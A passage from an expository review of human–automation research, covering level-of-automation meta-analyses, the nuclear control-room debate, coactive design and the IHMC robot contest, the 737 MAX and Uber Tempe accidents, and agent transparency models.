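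The pilots' instructions complicate this. Hancock told them that after the fully automated trial he would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. He did this to make sure they watched the computer, but it also meant they had to keep a running count. Keeping count may have slowed their responses to the gauges, regardless of whether they or the computer fired the weapon.

### What a summary by significance can hide

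Onnasch and her colleagues ranked results by significance because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. This method can combine very different experiments, but it scores a difference that just misses significance as zero. Whether a difference reaches significance depends heavily on the number of people tested. If automation slowed recovery by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, an experiment with fifty people in each of two groups would detect it about 98% of the time, but one with ten in each group would detect it only about 40% of the time. An average near zero may therefore mean that the effects are small, that they point in different directions, or that the experiments were too small to detect them.

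The method also leaves out the size of gains and losses. Suppose more automation saves a minute on every routine job but adds thirty minutes whenever it fails. If it fails once in a thousand jobs, the time saved far exceeds the time lost, but it may not outweigh the harm if each failure damages a reactor. A designer needs to know the size of the gain, the size of the loss and the failure rate, but tau gives only the direction of an effect and how consistent it is.

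The ranking of automation also has problems. The researchers always ranked manual control lowest, so part of any trend may come from the step between no automation and some, which is little help in judging how much is best. They also wrote that stages and levels could rank all the conditions compared in each experiment. Endsley and Kaber's levels 3 and 4 appear to be a pair that can't be ranked this way. At level 3 the computer carries out the whole action but plays no part in the decision, while at level 4 it helps with both the decision and the action.

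The 2014 researchers' main practical claim for designers was that each increase in automation seems to improve routine performance but raise the risk after a breakdown, so no intermediate level avoids the tradeoff. They were replying to the view, encouraged by Endsley and Kiris's results, that a medium level is best. The 2014 data support the tradeoff as a general tendency, but ranks can't show whether the loss grows steadily or stays small until some point and then grows quickly.

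### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the trade-off applied to skilled people doing complex work. In a talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they listed control-room simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. They wrote in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that, in their experience, such models had predicted little about how operators performed.

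They pointed out that only four of the eighteen experiments in the meta-analysis had used participants other than students. In routine conditions, airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation, military personnel who weren't specialists in the task did worse, and the experiments with air traffic controllers and active-duty military personnel found no effect. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect there either. This was a good reason to doubt that the trade-off had been established for complex work. It was much weaker evidence that the trade-off doesn't occur there, because only one of the four experiments had tested for it after a breakdown.

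Jamieson and Skraaning also reported that practitioners had trouble using levels of automation. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written policies based on a fixed order of levels, then abandoned them. Pilots select the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system separately and in many combinations, which don't fall into a single order from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes.

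In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning ran their main test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised procedure system, working manually and at three increasing degrees of automation. During the procedures, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. More automation didn't reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at dealing with the failure. Their situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

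Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important was that the experiment hadn't tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when an automated assistant stops working or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system that helped the crews kept working, and a better assistant should help people deal with a broken valve.

Their second objection was that awareness had been measured by having crews judge how important various plant readings were. General knowledge of the plant would help an operator score well, but she may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This weakens the most striking result, although crews who knew which readings mattered had one part of the understanding they needed.

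The third objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own opinions. When asked directly about out-of-the-loop problems, the crews reported more of them as automation increased. These reports didn't match the crews' measured performance, and operators' impressions can be wrong. But licensed operators may recognise a risk that a few scenarios don't reveal.

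The fourth objection was that the experiment had only eight crews. In a comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations of the differences between each crew's two scores. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The small sample doesn't explain the gain in awareness as easily, because Jamieson and Skraaning described that gain as a large effect when they first reported it.

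Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare a gain in normal operation with a loss after failure. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open for complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and still concluded that designers of complex systems lack evidence for the trade-off.

Both positions can be right within their limits. The laboratory experiments make a trade-off likely for students who have learned a task in a few hours and suddenly lose the machine's help, but they don't show how large it would be for a crew with years of training. The nuclear experiment suggests that more automation needn't harm such a crew when something other than the automation breaks in the plant. It doesn't show what would happen if the procedure system itself skipped a step.

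### Failures of the machine and failures to show them

The disagreement about the valve led to a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argued that a definition can be too narrow or too broad to test a model of human performance properly, and they used three aviation events to challenge the narrow kind. Norman's China Airlines 747 raises the same difficulty, because under a narrow definition only its engine failed, but the crew had to take over from an autopilot whose work they hadn't followed.

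Better feedback might have helped that crew more than a lower degree of automation, and the same may be true of the nuclear crews. A full-scale simulator reproduces the control room's instruments, so the operators could check the plant even when the computer was carrying out the procedure. In many laboratory tasks, the participant has one screen, and what it displays changes with the automation. If feedback explains part of the difference, the trade-off could be real in the laboratory tasks and weak in the control room even if expertise had little effect. Neither group of experiments varied the display independently of the automation, although Skraaning and Jamieson did in later work on transparency in nuclear plants.

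Hall and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating the two by comparing computerised procedures for nuclear plants. The simplest kind displays the written instructions much as paper would. Others add live plant readings, or controls that let the operator act from the same screen. The results only partly supported their predictions, but there were some performance benefits when the procedures included readings without controls, which gave operators more information but still required them to act elsewhere.

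In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), which is about airliners, Randall Mumaw thought that classifying failures had some value but was the wrong priority for human factors specialists. He argued that their main job is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour. That includes times when the automation performs as designed but the flight still ends in a safety event. An experiment that only switches the automation off would never reproduce those cases.

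## What makes a machine a team player, 2002 to 2018

Some researchers measured how much work to give a machine, while others studied how a person and a machine could work together. Christoffersen and Woods argued in 2002 that many complex systems work only because their operators are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate and cooperate badly, even though people usually blame human error when such systems fail. They wanted machines to become "team players", which they thought required both observability and directability.

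### One property without the other

When ice forms unevenly on an aircraft's wings, one wing produces less lift than the other, and the autopilot compensates. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes how the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot is close to its limit, a problem Norman had pointed out in 1989. More authority wouldn't help the crew in this situation, because they can already disconnect the autopilot at any time but don't know they have a reason to.

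*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes how, in 2013, a team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) programmed a simulated humanoid robot to pick up a hose. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back. The robot couldn't check whether it had hold of the hose, and the script gave the operator no chance to check either. After many failures, the team made the script run one step at a time and display each movement in advance. The operator could now see that a grasp was going wrong, but she could only abandon the script and write another. In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip a step.

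The team used this version in a robotics contest, where only half of the 50 scripts ran without the operator intervening. Eight failed even with her help, and she recovered from each failure by trying again or using another method.

The first version gave the operator neither property, the second gave only observability, and the third gave both. Johnson and colleagues report no success rates for the first two and describe no version in which the operator could edit the steps without seeing them. The case shows that a display wasn't enough, but not whether the two properties together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

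### What people do when they coordinate

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) examined how people work together to find what coordination requires. They started from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation and extended it to relay races, driving in traffic and coaching football. They define a joint activity as one in which people intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together are working in parallel rather than jointly.

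People in a joint activity make what the theory calls a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the work of coordinating. Suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. If a friend makes the arrangement for them, Bob may see Alice turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and drive off. Or, if Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may assume that he now knows the way. If they agree directly, Alice knows to drive more slowly, and each knows to signal before leaving the other. An autopilot that disengages quietly, as one did near Miami in 1972, fails to meet the requirement to signal before leaving.

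The compact supports three further requirements. People must be able to predict one another's actions, as a relay runner does when she starts accelerating before the baton reaches her. They must be able to redirect one another when conditions change. They also need common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. It comes from their training and past experience, what has happened so far in the activity, and what they can see of its present state.

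Common ground decays, so people have to keep checking and repairing it. In one operation, a senior anaesthetist returned to the room and remarked that the monitors showed a fast heart rate. The junior replied that this was better than too slow. From that answer, the senior could tell that the heart rate had dropped and that the treatment had overshot, and the two could start looking for the cause. The captain in the altitude overshoot had no similar help to correct his mistaken belief.

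Displaying information doesn't necessarily create common ground. During an army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared screen, but the brigade commander phoned one of his staff because he couldn't tell whether the man had seen it. Clark describes four steps in successful communication: the receiver attends to a message, perceives its contents, understands them and acts on them. A pilot who presses ACCEPT shows that she has noticed the prompt, but she may not have understood the plan, and pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often hadn't.

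The theory is based on examples like these and on earlier research into language. Klein and his co-authors didn't test whether machines that met the requirements would perform better.

### The ten challenges

Klein, Woods and colleagues turned the theory into ten challenges for the designers of automated agents. The challenges about authority require that people can direct an agent, that the agent can take part in negotiating goals when the situation changes, and that its plans stay open to revision. They favoured directing agents through policies, which are explicit limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change while it is running, without rewriting its code. An operator could tighten the limits on an agent that was performing badly, which would also make it easier to predict.

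To meet the communication challenges, an agent must make its status and intentions obvious, interpret the signals of the people it works with, and help direct their attention without flooding them with messages. It must also signal when it can no longer do its part. Klein, Woods and colleagues knew that they were contradicting the common advice to build systems that are transparent in the sense that users barely notice them. Their agents would instead be transparent in the sense that users could see what the agents were doing and intended to do.

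Some of the aims conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's way of working may become harder to predict, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Every signal and check also takes time and energy, so the last challenge is to limit how much of both coordination uses.

Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought future agents might take part like novices or young children, interpreting instructions too literally and anticipating poorly. Designers also can't build directly from an instruction to make intentions obvious, because it doesn't specify which intentions matter, who needs to know them or when.

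### Charting who depends on whom

Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design to answer such questions. They begin with interdependence, the relationships people and machines use to manage their dependence on one another. Hard dependencies are necessary for the work, as when a robot needs help to lift a heavy load. Soft dependencies are optional but can improve the work, as when one person warns another to watch her step. In their view, soft dependencies often separate great teams from good ones.

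Meeting one dependency can create another. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to find a safe path, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog leads. Designers therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever they add something.

The analysis starts with a chart that breaks a task into the capacities it needs. For each capacity, the designer rates one party as the performer and the others as possible supporters. The performer is rated green if it can manage alone, yellow if it is unreliable, orange if it can do only part of the job, and red if it can't do it. A supporter is rated green if its help would make the work more efficient, yellow if its help would make the work more reliable, orange if its help is necessary, and red if it can't help.

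Johnson and colleagues apply this to a control system that the engineer Terrence Fong developed for a mobile robot. The robot can avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudges whether it can drive through them. The table adds to their example the assumption that the robot can send the operator only occasional pictures, which are not enough for her to spot obstacles or steer.

| Capacity needed | Robot as performer | Human as supporter |
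|---|---|---|
| Detect an obstacle | Green: reliable | Red: can't help |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow: sometimes wrong | Yellow: can make the judgement more reliable |
| Drive through it or around it | Green: reliable | Red: can't help |

Only the middle row offers a useful way to work together. If the designer decides to support it, three requirements follow:

- **Observability:** the operator must be able to see the obstacle, or she can't judge it.
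- **Predictability:** the robot must ask for help before it proceeds, so that she can rely on being asked.
- **Directability:** her answer must change what the robot does.

Fong met all three with a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain. The operator could help only in those cases. If the robot misjudged ten obstacles in a hundred but was uncertain about only six of those ten, four errors would remain even if the operator answered every question correctly.

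When the operator didn't answer in time, the robot made the decision itself. Fong could have met the same three requirements with a robot that waited indefinitely. The chart identifies what the operator must see and be able to change, but not what happens if she does nothing, which is what distinguishes consent from exception.

A full analysis would also reverse the roles, with the human driving and the robot assisting. The performer column resembles Fitts's list, but it rates a particular robot on a particular task. The supporter column is the main addition, because it shows where one party could help with work the other is already doing.

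### The robotics contest

The IHMC team used this method to design its control software and operator interface for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely operated a simulated humanoid. They had five attempts of up to 30 minutes each at walking over difficult ground, connecting a hose and driving a car. The network added a delay of at least half a second, and DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous.

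With that delay, an operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the IHMC team worked hard to make its walking reliable. They didn't automate recognising the hose, because a person could do that easily. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one on her screen. If the robot's estimate of its position drifted, the two hoses no longer lined up, so she could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

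She also had a virtual arm, which showed the position the robot's arm would take before it moved and turned red if the arm couldn't reach that position. She used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands in the hose task. For the other 1% she moved the joints individually, and without that option the team would have failed three of its five hose runs.

IHMC scored 52 points out of 60, and the next team scored 39. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, and Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to the ways the operator could recover when something went wrong. IHMC had accepted that more communication would use more bandwidth, and three of the other eight teams in the published results used less bandwidth than it did.

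The result is impressive, but it isn't a controlled test of coactive design, because the teams had different programmers, operators and walking software, and the method's inventors belonged to the winning team. Johnson and colleagues also cite a field study by other researchers, in which scientists working with a distant robot in the desert couldn't watch it carry out their commands and were unsure why it made certain decisions. Those difficulties independently support the need for observability and predictability. The scientists also had no authority over some of the robot's actions, but Johnson and colleagues could only suppose that more directability would have helped.

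### The argument over levels

Critics also used interdependence as an alternative to levels of automation. Johnson and colleagues argued that dividing up tasks leaves out the work that people and machines do together. They quoted an old observation from organisation theory that coordination problems disappear if one takes the assignment of tasks literally. Fong's system illustrates their point, because "the robot judges the obstacle" is a complete assignment but omits the picture and the question.

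When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. Even Sheridan, co-author of the original scale, doubted that dividing functions between people and machines could become a science. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he wrote that design would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

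The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force, summarises David Kaber and Mica Endsley's 2018 defence of levels of automation. They argued that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by setting out the ways people and machines can share control. Levels also let researchers test systematically how automation affects workload, awareness and performance. Kaber and Endsley added that a machine can change level during use, and that designers have to decide how much control to give it whatever theory they prefer.

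The National Academies report concludes that these arguments refute the critics, but Endsley chaired the committee that wrote it. Her third point does answer the complaint that levels are static, and in Inagaki's take-off model, for example, authority moves between human and machine. Her fourth point is also right, as Fong's unanswered question shows. But designers cannot work out from either point what the operator needs to see. The committee wrote that designers had few methods for analysing interactions between people and machines in detail, and called Johnson's work a promising effort to supply one.

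The case for interdependence had a weakness too, because it rested mainly on accidents, observation, analogies with human teams and one contest. Researchers had compared levels of automation in many controlled experiments, though these predicted little about skilled crews in complex work. An experiment on interdependence could have given the same operators the same robot, with and without the display and with and without the means to edit its actions. Until someone did this, the theory had good examples of how coordination fails but no measure of how much each property improves it. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about levels, but they also warned against relying on teamwork or any other single idea.

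Levels of automation and coactive design are compatible if designers use them for different purposes. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) proposed using levels early to compare broad divisions of work, and coactive design later to work out the interaction in detail and refine it on prototypes.

Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, have since combined an eight-level scale with diagrams of teamwork for supervising uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts tried interfaces for two of the levels, and found neither preferable in every situation. The researchers then designed a mixture that automated gathering and interpreting information more than choosing actions, and two other experts evaluated it. The experts' preferences varied with the step of the decision and the circumstances, which the stage model of 2000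 already allowed for, though four opinions are slight evidence. The design's label "human-approved" can also obscure who decides, because in one control mode an action with that label goes ahead either when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown runs out.

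## The Boeing 737 MAX and Uber test car accidents, 2018 and 2019

Between March 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and an Uber test car hit a pedestrian, killing 347 people in total. On the airliners, an automatic function had the authority to push the nose down repeatedly while the crew pulled it up. The test car detected the pedestrian but lacked the authority to brake hard for her. In all three accidents, the automation gave its operators little useful notice of what it was doing.

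### A function missing from the manuals

The function on the airliners was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says Boeing added it for certification reasons. A vane on each side of the aircraft's nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A pilot who pulls on the control column moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser turns far enough, pulling on the column can't counteract it.

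MCAS relied on one vane to measure the plane's angle of attack. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. All 189 people on board died. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report PT. Lion Mentari Airlines Boeing 737-8 (MAX); PK-LQP* (2019), by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), describes how the cockpit indications contradicted one another. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall, while the instruments showed the aircraft fairly level and fast. On earlier 737s, an AOA DISAGREE message appeared when the two vanes gave different readings. On the MAX,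 this message worked only if the aircraft had an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air's lacked. Pilots who knew the older aircraft could have taken the missing message as a sign that the vanes agreed.

The manuals and training didn't mention MCAS either. The crew could have stopped it with a pair of switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser's motor. The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty vane, used these switches and landed safely. That crew had discussed the aircraft's recent faults with an engineer before departure and had a third pilot in the cockpit. Afterwards, their captain reported that the airspeeds and altitudes had disagreed, but he left out the shaking column and his use of the switches. The crew of flight 610 therefore lacked information most of all, because they had the means to disable MCAS but didn't know it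 existed.

For a time, the captain held his altitude by trimming the nose up after each activation. He then gave control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming this took, and the first officer, who had been busy with a checklist, trimmed too little. Like the autopilot in Norman's incidents of the 1980s, the captain had compensated silently and then handed over an aircraft in difficulty.

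### The second crash, step by step

After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give MAX pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement, but did not require formal training. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later stressed that Boeing had sent every MAX operator information about MCAS four months before the second crash. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had access to more information than the Lion Air crew when their own left vane failed on 10 March 2019.

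The timeline below comes from *Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ Operated by Ethiopian Airlines* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB). It gives the stabiliser's position in units, and at lower values the stabiliser pushes the nose further down. The last column is an interpretation of the recorded events.

| Minutes after the vane failed | What happened | What the crew lacked |
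|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left vane's reading jumped, reaching 74.5 degrees while the right vane read about 15. The captain's column began to shake | Information: a caution light referred only to anti-icing, and the crew didn't read out "left alpha vane" until 4:10 |
| 1:16 | MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds, while the captain pulled with a force of about 90 pounds | Both: no alert named MCAS, and pulling didn't stop it |
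| 1:38 | MCAS acted again. The captain interrupted it with his trim switches and brought the stabiliser back to 2.3 units | Control: he could interrupt MCAS but not dismiss it |
| 1:54 | The first officer suggested cutting power to the stabiliser, and the crew apparently did so | Control: the same switches disabled the pilots' electric trim |
| 3:10 | The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it wasn't working | Control |
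| 4:27 | With the power back on, the crew trimmed the nose up twice, very briefly | Control: MCAS had its power back too |
| 4:37 | MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 units. The recording ended 23 seconds later, with the nose more than 40 degrees down | Control |

MCAS was powerful partly because it moved the stabiliser quickly. During the second activation, it ran for about seven seconds, and the captain had to trim for nine seconds to return the stabiliser to its previous position.

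The recovery procedure stopped MCAS but did not correct the stabiliser's position. With electric power to the stabiliser off, pilots move it with a hand-operated wheel. The Independent reported that the wheel had failed to work because the aircraft was flying so fast. The force of the air on the tail grows with the square of the airspeed, and it rose by up to about 28% between the moment the crew cut the power and the highest speeds of the next few minutes. Pulling on the column added to the load on the stabiliser, but the nose dropped when the pilots pulled less.

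The engines had stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight. The false reading had also stopped the flight management computer from sending valid commands to the autothrottle. There was no alert for this, and the display stayed on "ARM" instead of changing to "N1" as it normally would. The pilots could still have pulled the thrust levers back manually. Both remarked on the speed, and an overspeed warning sounded for more than two minutes.

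### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the collision.

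| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Received no alert |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Received no alert |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that she would travel along the next lane | Received no alert |
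| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Received no alert |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began suppressing its response for one second | Received no alert, and looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Heard the alert |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

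Uber included the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, a risk that also complicates Inagaki and Sheridan's case for automatic braking. If the danger remained after the pause, the system would brake at up to 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), but only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down only gradually, leaving the person to handle the worst emergencies.

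At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. Police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. Because brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, the car might still have hit her, but at far less than 39 mph.

The Volvo also had collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors and a steady walking pace. In the simulations, Volvo's system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her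 in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

More transparency could have helped only if it had come before the operator's last chance to stop in time, about two seconds before impact. An alert at 1.2 seconds would have been too late, and by then only automatic braking could have made much difference. An earlier alert would have had to convey the system's uncertainty, for example by warning that it couldn't consistently classify an approaching object. If such warnings were frequent on ordinary streets, operators would have learned to ignore them. In the test car, the operator was responsible for handling emergencies without being alerted to them, a variant of Woods's double bind.

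### Wrong, strong and silent

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024, *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*) analyses the two airliner crashes. The title adds "wrong" to Woods and Sarter's "strong" and "silent", to describe a machine whose actions would be correct in a different situation. MCAS's response would have been reasonable if the aircraft had been about to stall, but neither was, and MCAS had no means of checking. In a later talk, Woods (2025) traced the warning about such "literal-minded" machines to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950.

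Uber's system also misjudged the situation and failed to warn its operator in time, but it had little authority to act. A weaker MCAS would have been safer, but the Uber car needed more authority to brake, so reducing a machine's authority is not a general remedy.

Dekker and Woods also argue that organisations knew about this risk but didn't act on it. The Tempe investigation gives this claim some support. The NTSB cites research going back to 1982 on how poorly people monitor automation that seldom fails. After a 2016 crash in Florida involving a partly automated car, the agency had asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention. Uber had no safety division, and its supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras facing its operators. About five months before the Tempe crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car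 from two to one.

Uber adopted practical remedies before it resumed testing in December 2018. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second operator back in each car, and installed cameras that alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the danger of complacency. The company had foreseen distraction, since it had banned phones and installed cameras, but it may have seen distraction as a matter of discipline rather than a predictable result of the job it had designed.

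KNKT found that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction were consistent with industry guidance but turned out to be wrong. A manufacturer can follow such guidance without consulting the research that contradicts it, so the regulators and committees that write the guidance are partly responsible for applying that research. Woods argues more broadly that organisations expect large benefits from deploying more autonomous systems, which creates pressure to deploy them before anyone understands the risks. This is plausible for both Boeing and Uber, but a general pressure doesn't explain why a particular engineer or manager made a particular choice.

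### Sensors, attention and the limits of accident evidence

MCAS's reliance on one vane is a simpler but incomplete explanation of the airliner crashes. The right vane was working on both flights, so comparing the two vanes would probably have prevented both crashes. Boeing's revised MCAS does compare them, but it also acts only once per event and can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column. These limits on its authority would have been unnecessary if redundancy were enough. Two vanes that disagree also don't show which one is wrong, so MCAS has to stop acting and the pilots need to know that it has stopped.

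A lack of redundancy explains much less about the Tempe crash. Uber's car had a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor failures. It detected the woman in plenty of time but misinterpreted what it detected.

The usual explanation for the Tempe crash is the operator's inattention, and there is strong evidence that an attentive operator would have prevented it. She was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. But this doesn't mean Uber could rely on its operators to stay attentive. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB considered prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also listed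 Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing causes.

Investigators had a similar argument about the Ethiopian pilots. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report blamed Boeing alone and described the dive as "unrecoverable", and both French and US investigators criticised it. The NTSB said the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. The recordings support part of each view. The crew cut power to the electric trim only 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, but they did so before trimming the nose back up, although Boeing's instructions allowed them to trim first, and they left the thrust high. They also faced a shaking column, conflicting airspeeds and ground warnings, and the first officer had 361 hours of flying experience. Even if a crew could have recovered, researchers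 would have to put many crews through the same failure in a simulator, without warning them, to estimate how many would have.

The investigators disagreed about why the vane had failed. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit it, while the Ethiopian report described earlier electrical and flight control faults that a bird strike couldn't explain.

The Indonesian committee found nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash (Nuralam, *KNKT Reveals Factors Contributing to Lion Air Crash*, 2019), and removing any one of several might have saved the aircraft. Where one locates the failure also depends on how widely one defines the system, a difficulty that Chiou discusses in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). MCAS worked as designed on the reading it received, so under a narrow definition the only failure would be a broken vane, while a wider one would also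 include the missing alert, the manuals and the workshop that had repaired Lion Air's vane.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same faulty vane and ended safely. But that flight also had different pilots, an extra person in the cockpit and a better briefing, so the safe landing can't show how much the briefing helped. Uber likewise revised its object tracking, emergency braking, staffing, cameras and training within nine months of the Tempe crash, so a safer record afterwards could not have shown which changes mattered.

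## Testing transparency as a design principle, 2013 to 2025

Unlike accidents, experiments can isolate the effect of a better display. Experimenters give people the same machine and the same authority over it, and change only how much information it shows. Such experiments are fairly recent. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for studies published since 2000, and the oldest that qualified for their review dated from 2014.

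### From design advice to levels

Researchers first had to decide what more transparent automation should show. In their 2004 paper on trust, Lee and See recommended showing the automation's purpose, its past performance and its process for reaching results. They also recommended showing intermediate results in a form simple enough for operators to follow, and relating the automation's purpose and range of use to the operator's goals. A VNAV function that followed this advice would show what each descent mode is for, how closely its recent descents matched the plan, and which wind it used in its latest calculation.

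The advice is useful to a designer, but it doesn't specify which item to add first or what would count as a little more transparency. Lyons's 2013 model sorted the information by whether it was about the robot or the person. Information about the robot, such as its goals and reasoning, helps the person understand it. Information about the person shows her what the robot has understood about her. If she can see that the robot has wrongly classed her as idle, she can correct it before it gives her more work. Only one of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used this model. It tested an automated car that displayed when its automated mode was available, what it had detected and why it was making a manoeuvre, all of which is information about the machine.

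Most of the experiments that followed a single model used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels match the perception, comprehension and projection in Endsley's definition of situation awareness. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the levels as what the agent is trying to do, why it is doing it, and what should happen as a result. The third level includes the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

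Researchers at the University of Western Australia have built displays for all three levels of the same task. A student chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. She compares their travel time, fuel use and ease of detection, and the weights of these criteria vary between missions. Hazards on the map, such as storms, change some of the scores. An automated aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and recommends a vehicle, but it is sometimes wrong. The table combines displays from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) and *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023).

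| SAT level | What the level adds | Display in the vehicle task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is trying to do | A table with larger rows for the criteria that the aid weights more heavily |
| 2 | Why it recommends this vehicle | "Better" or "poorer" beside each vehicle for each criterion, and bar charts of the aid's final scores |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | Symbols above the bars for the hazards the aid has counted, with the amount each one adds or subtracts |

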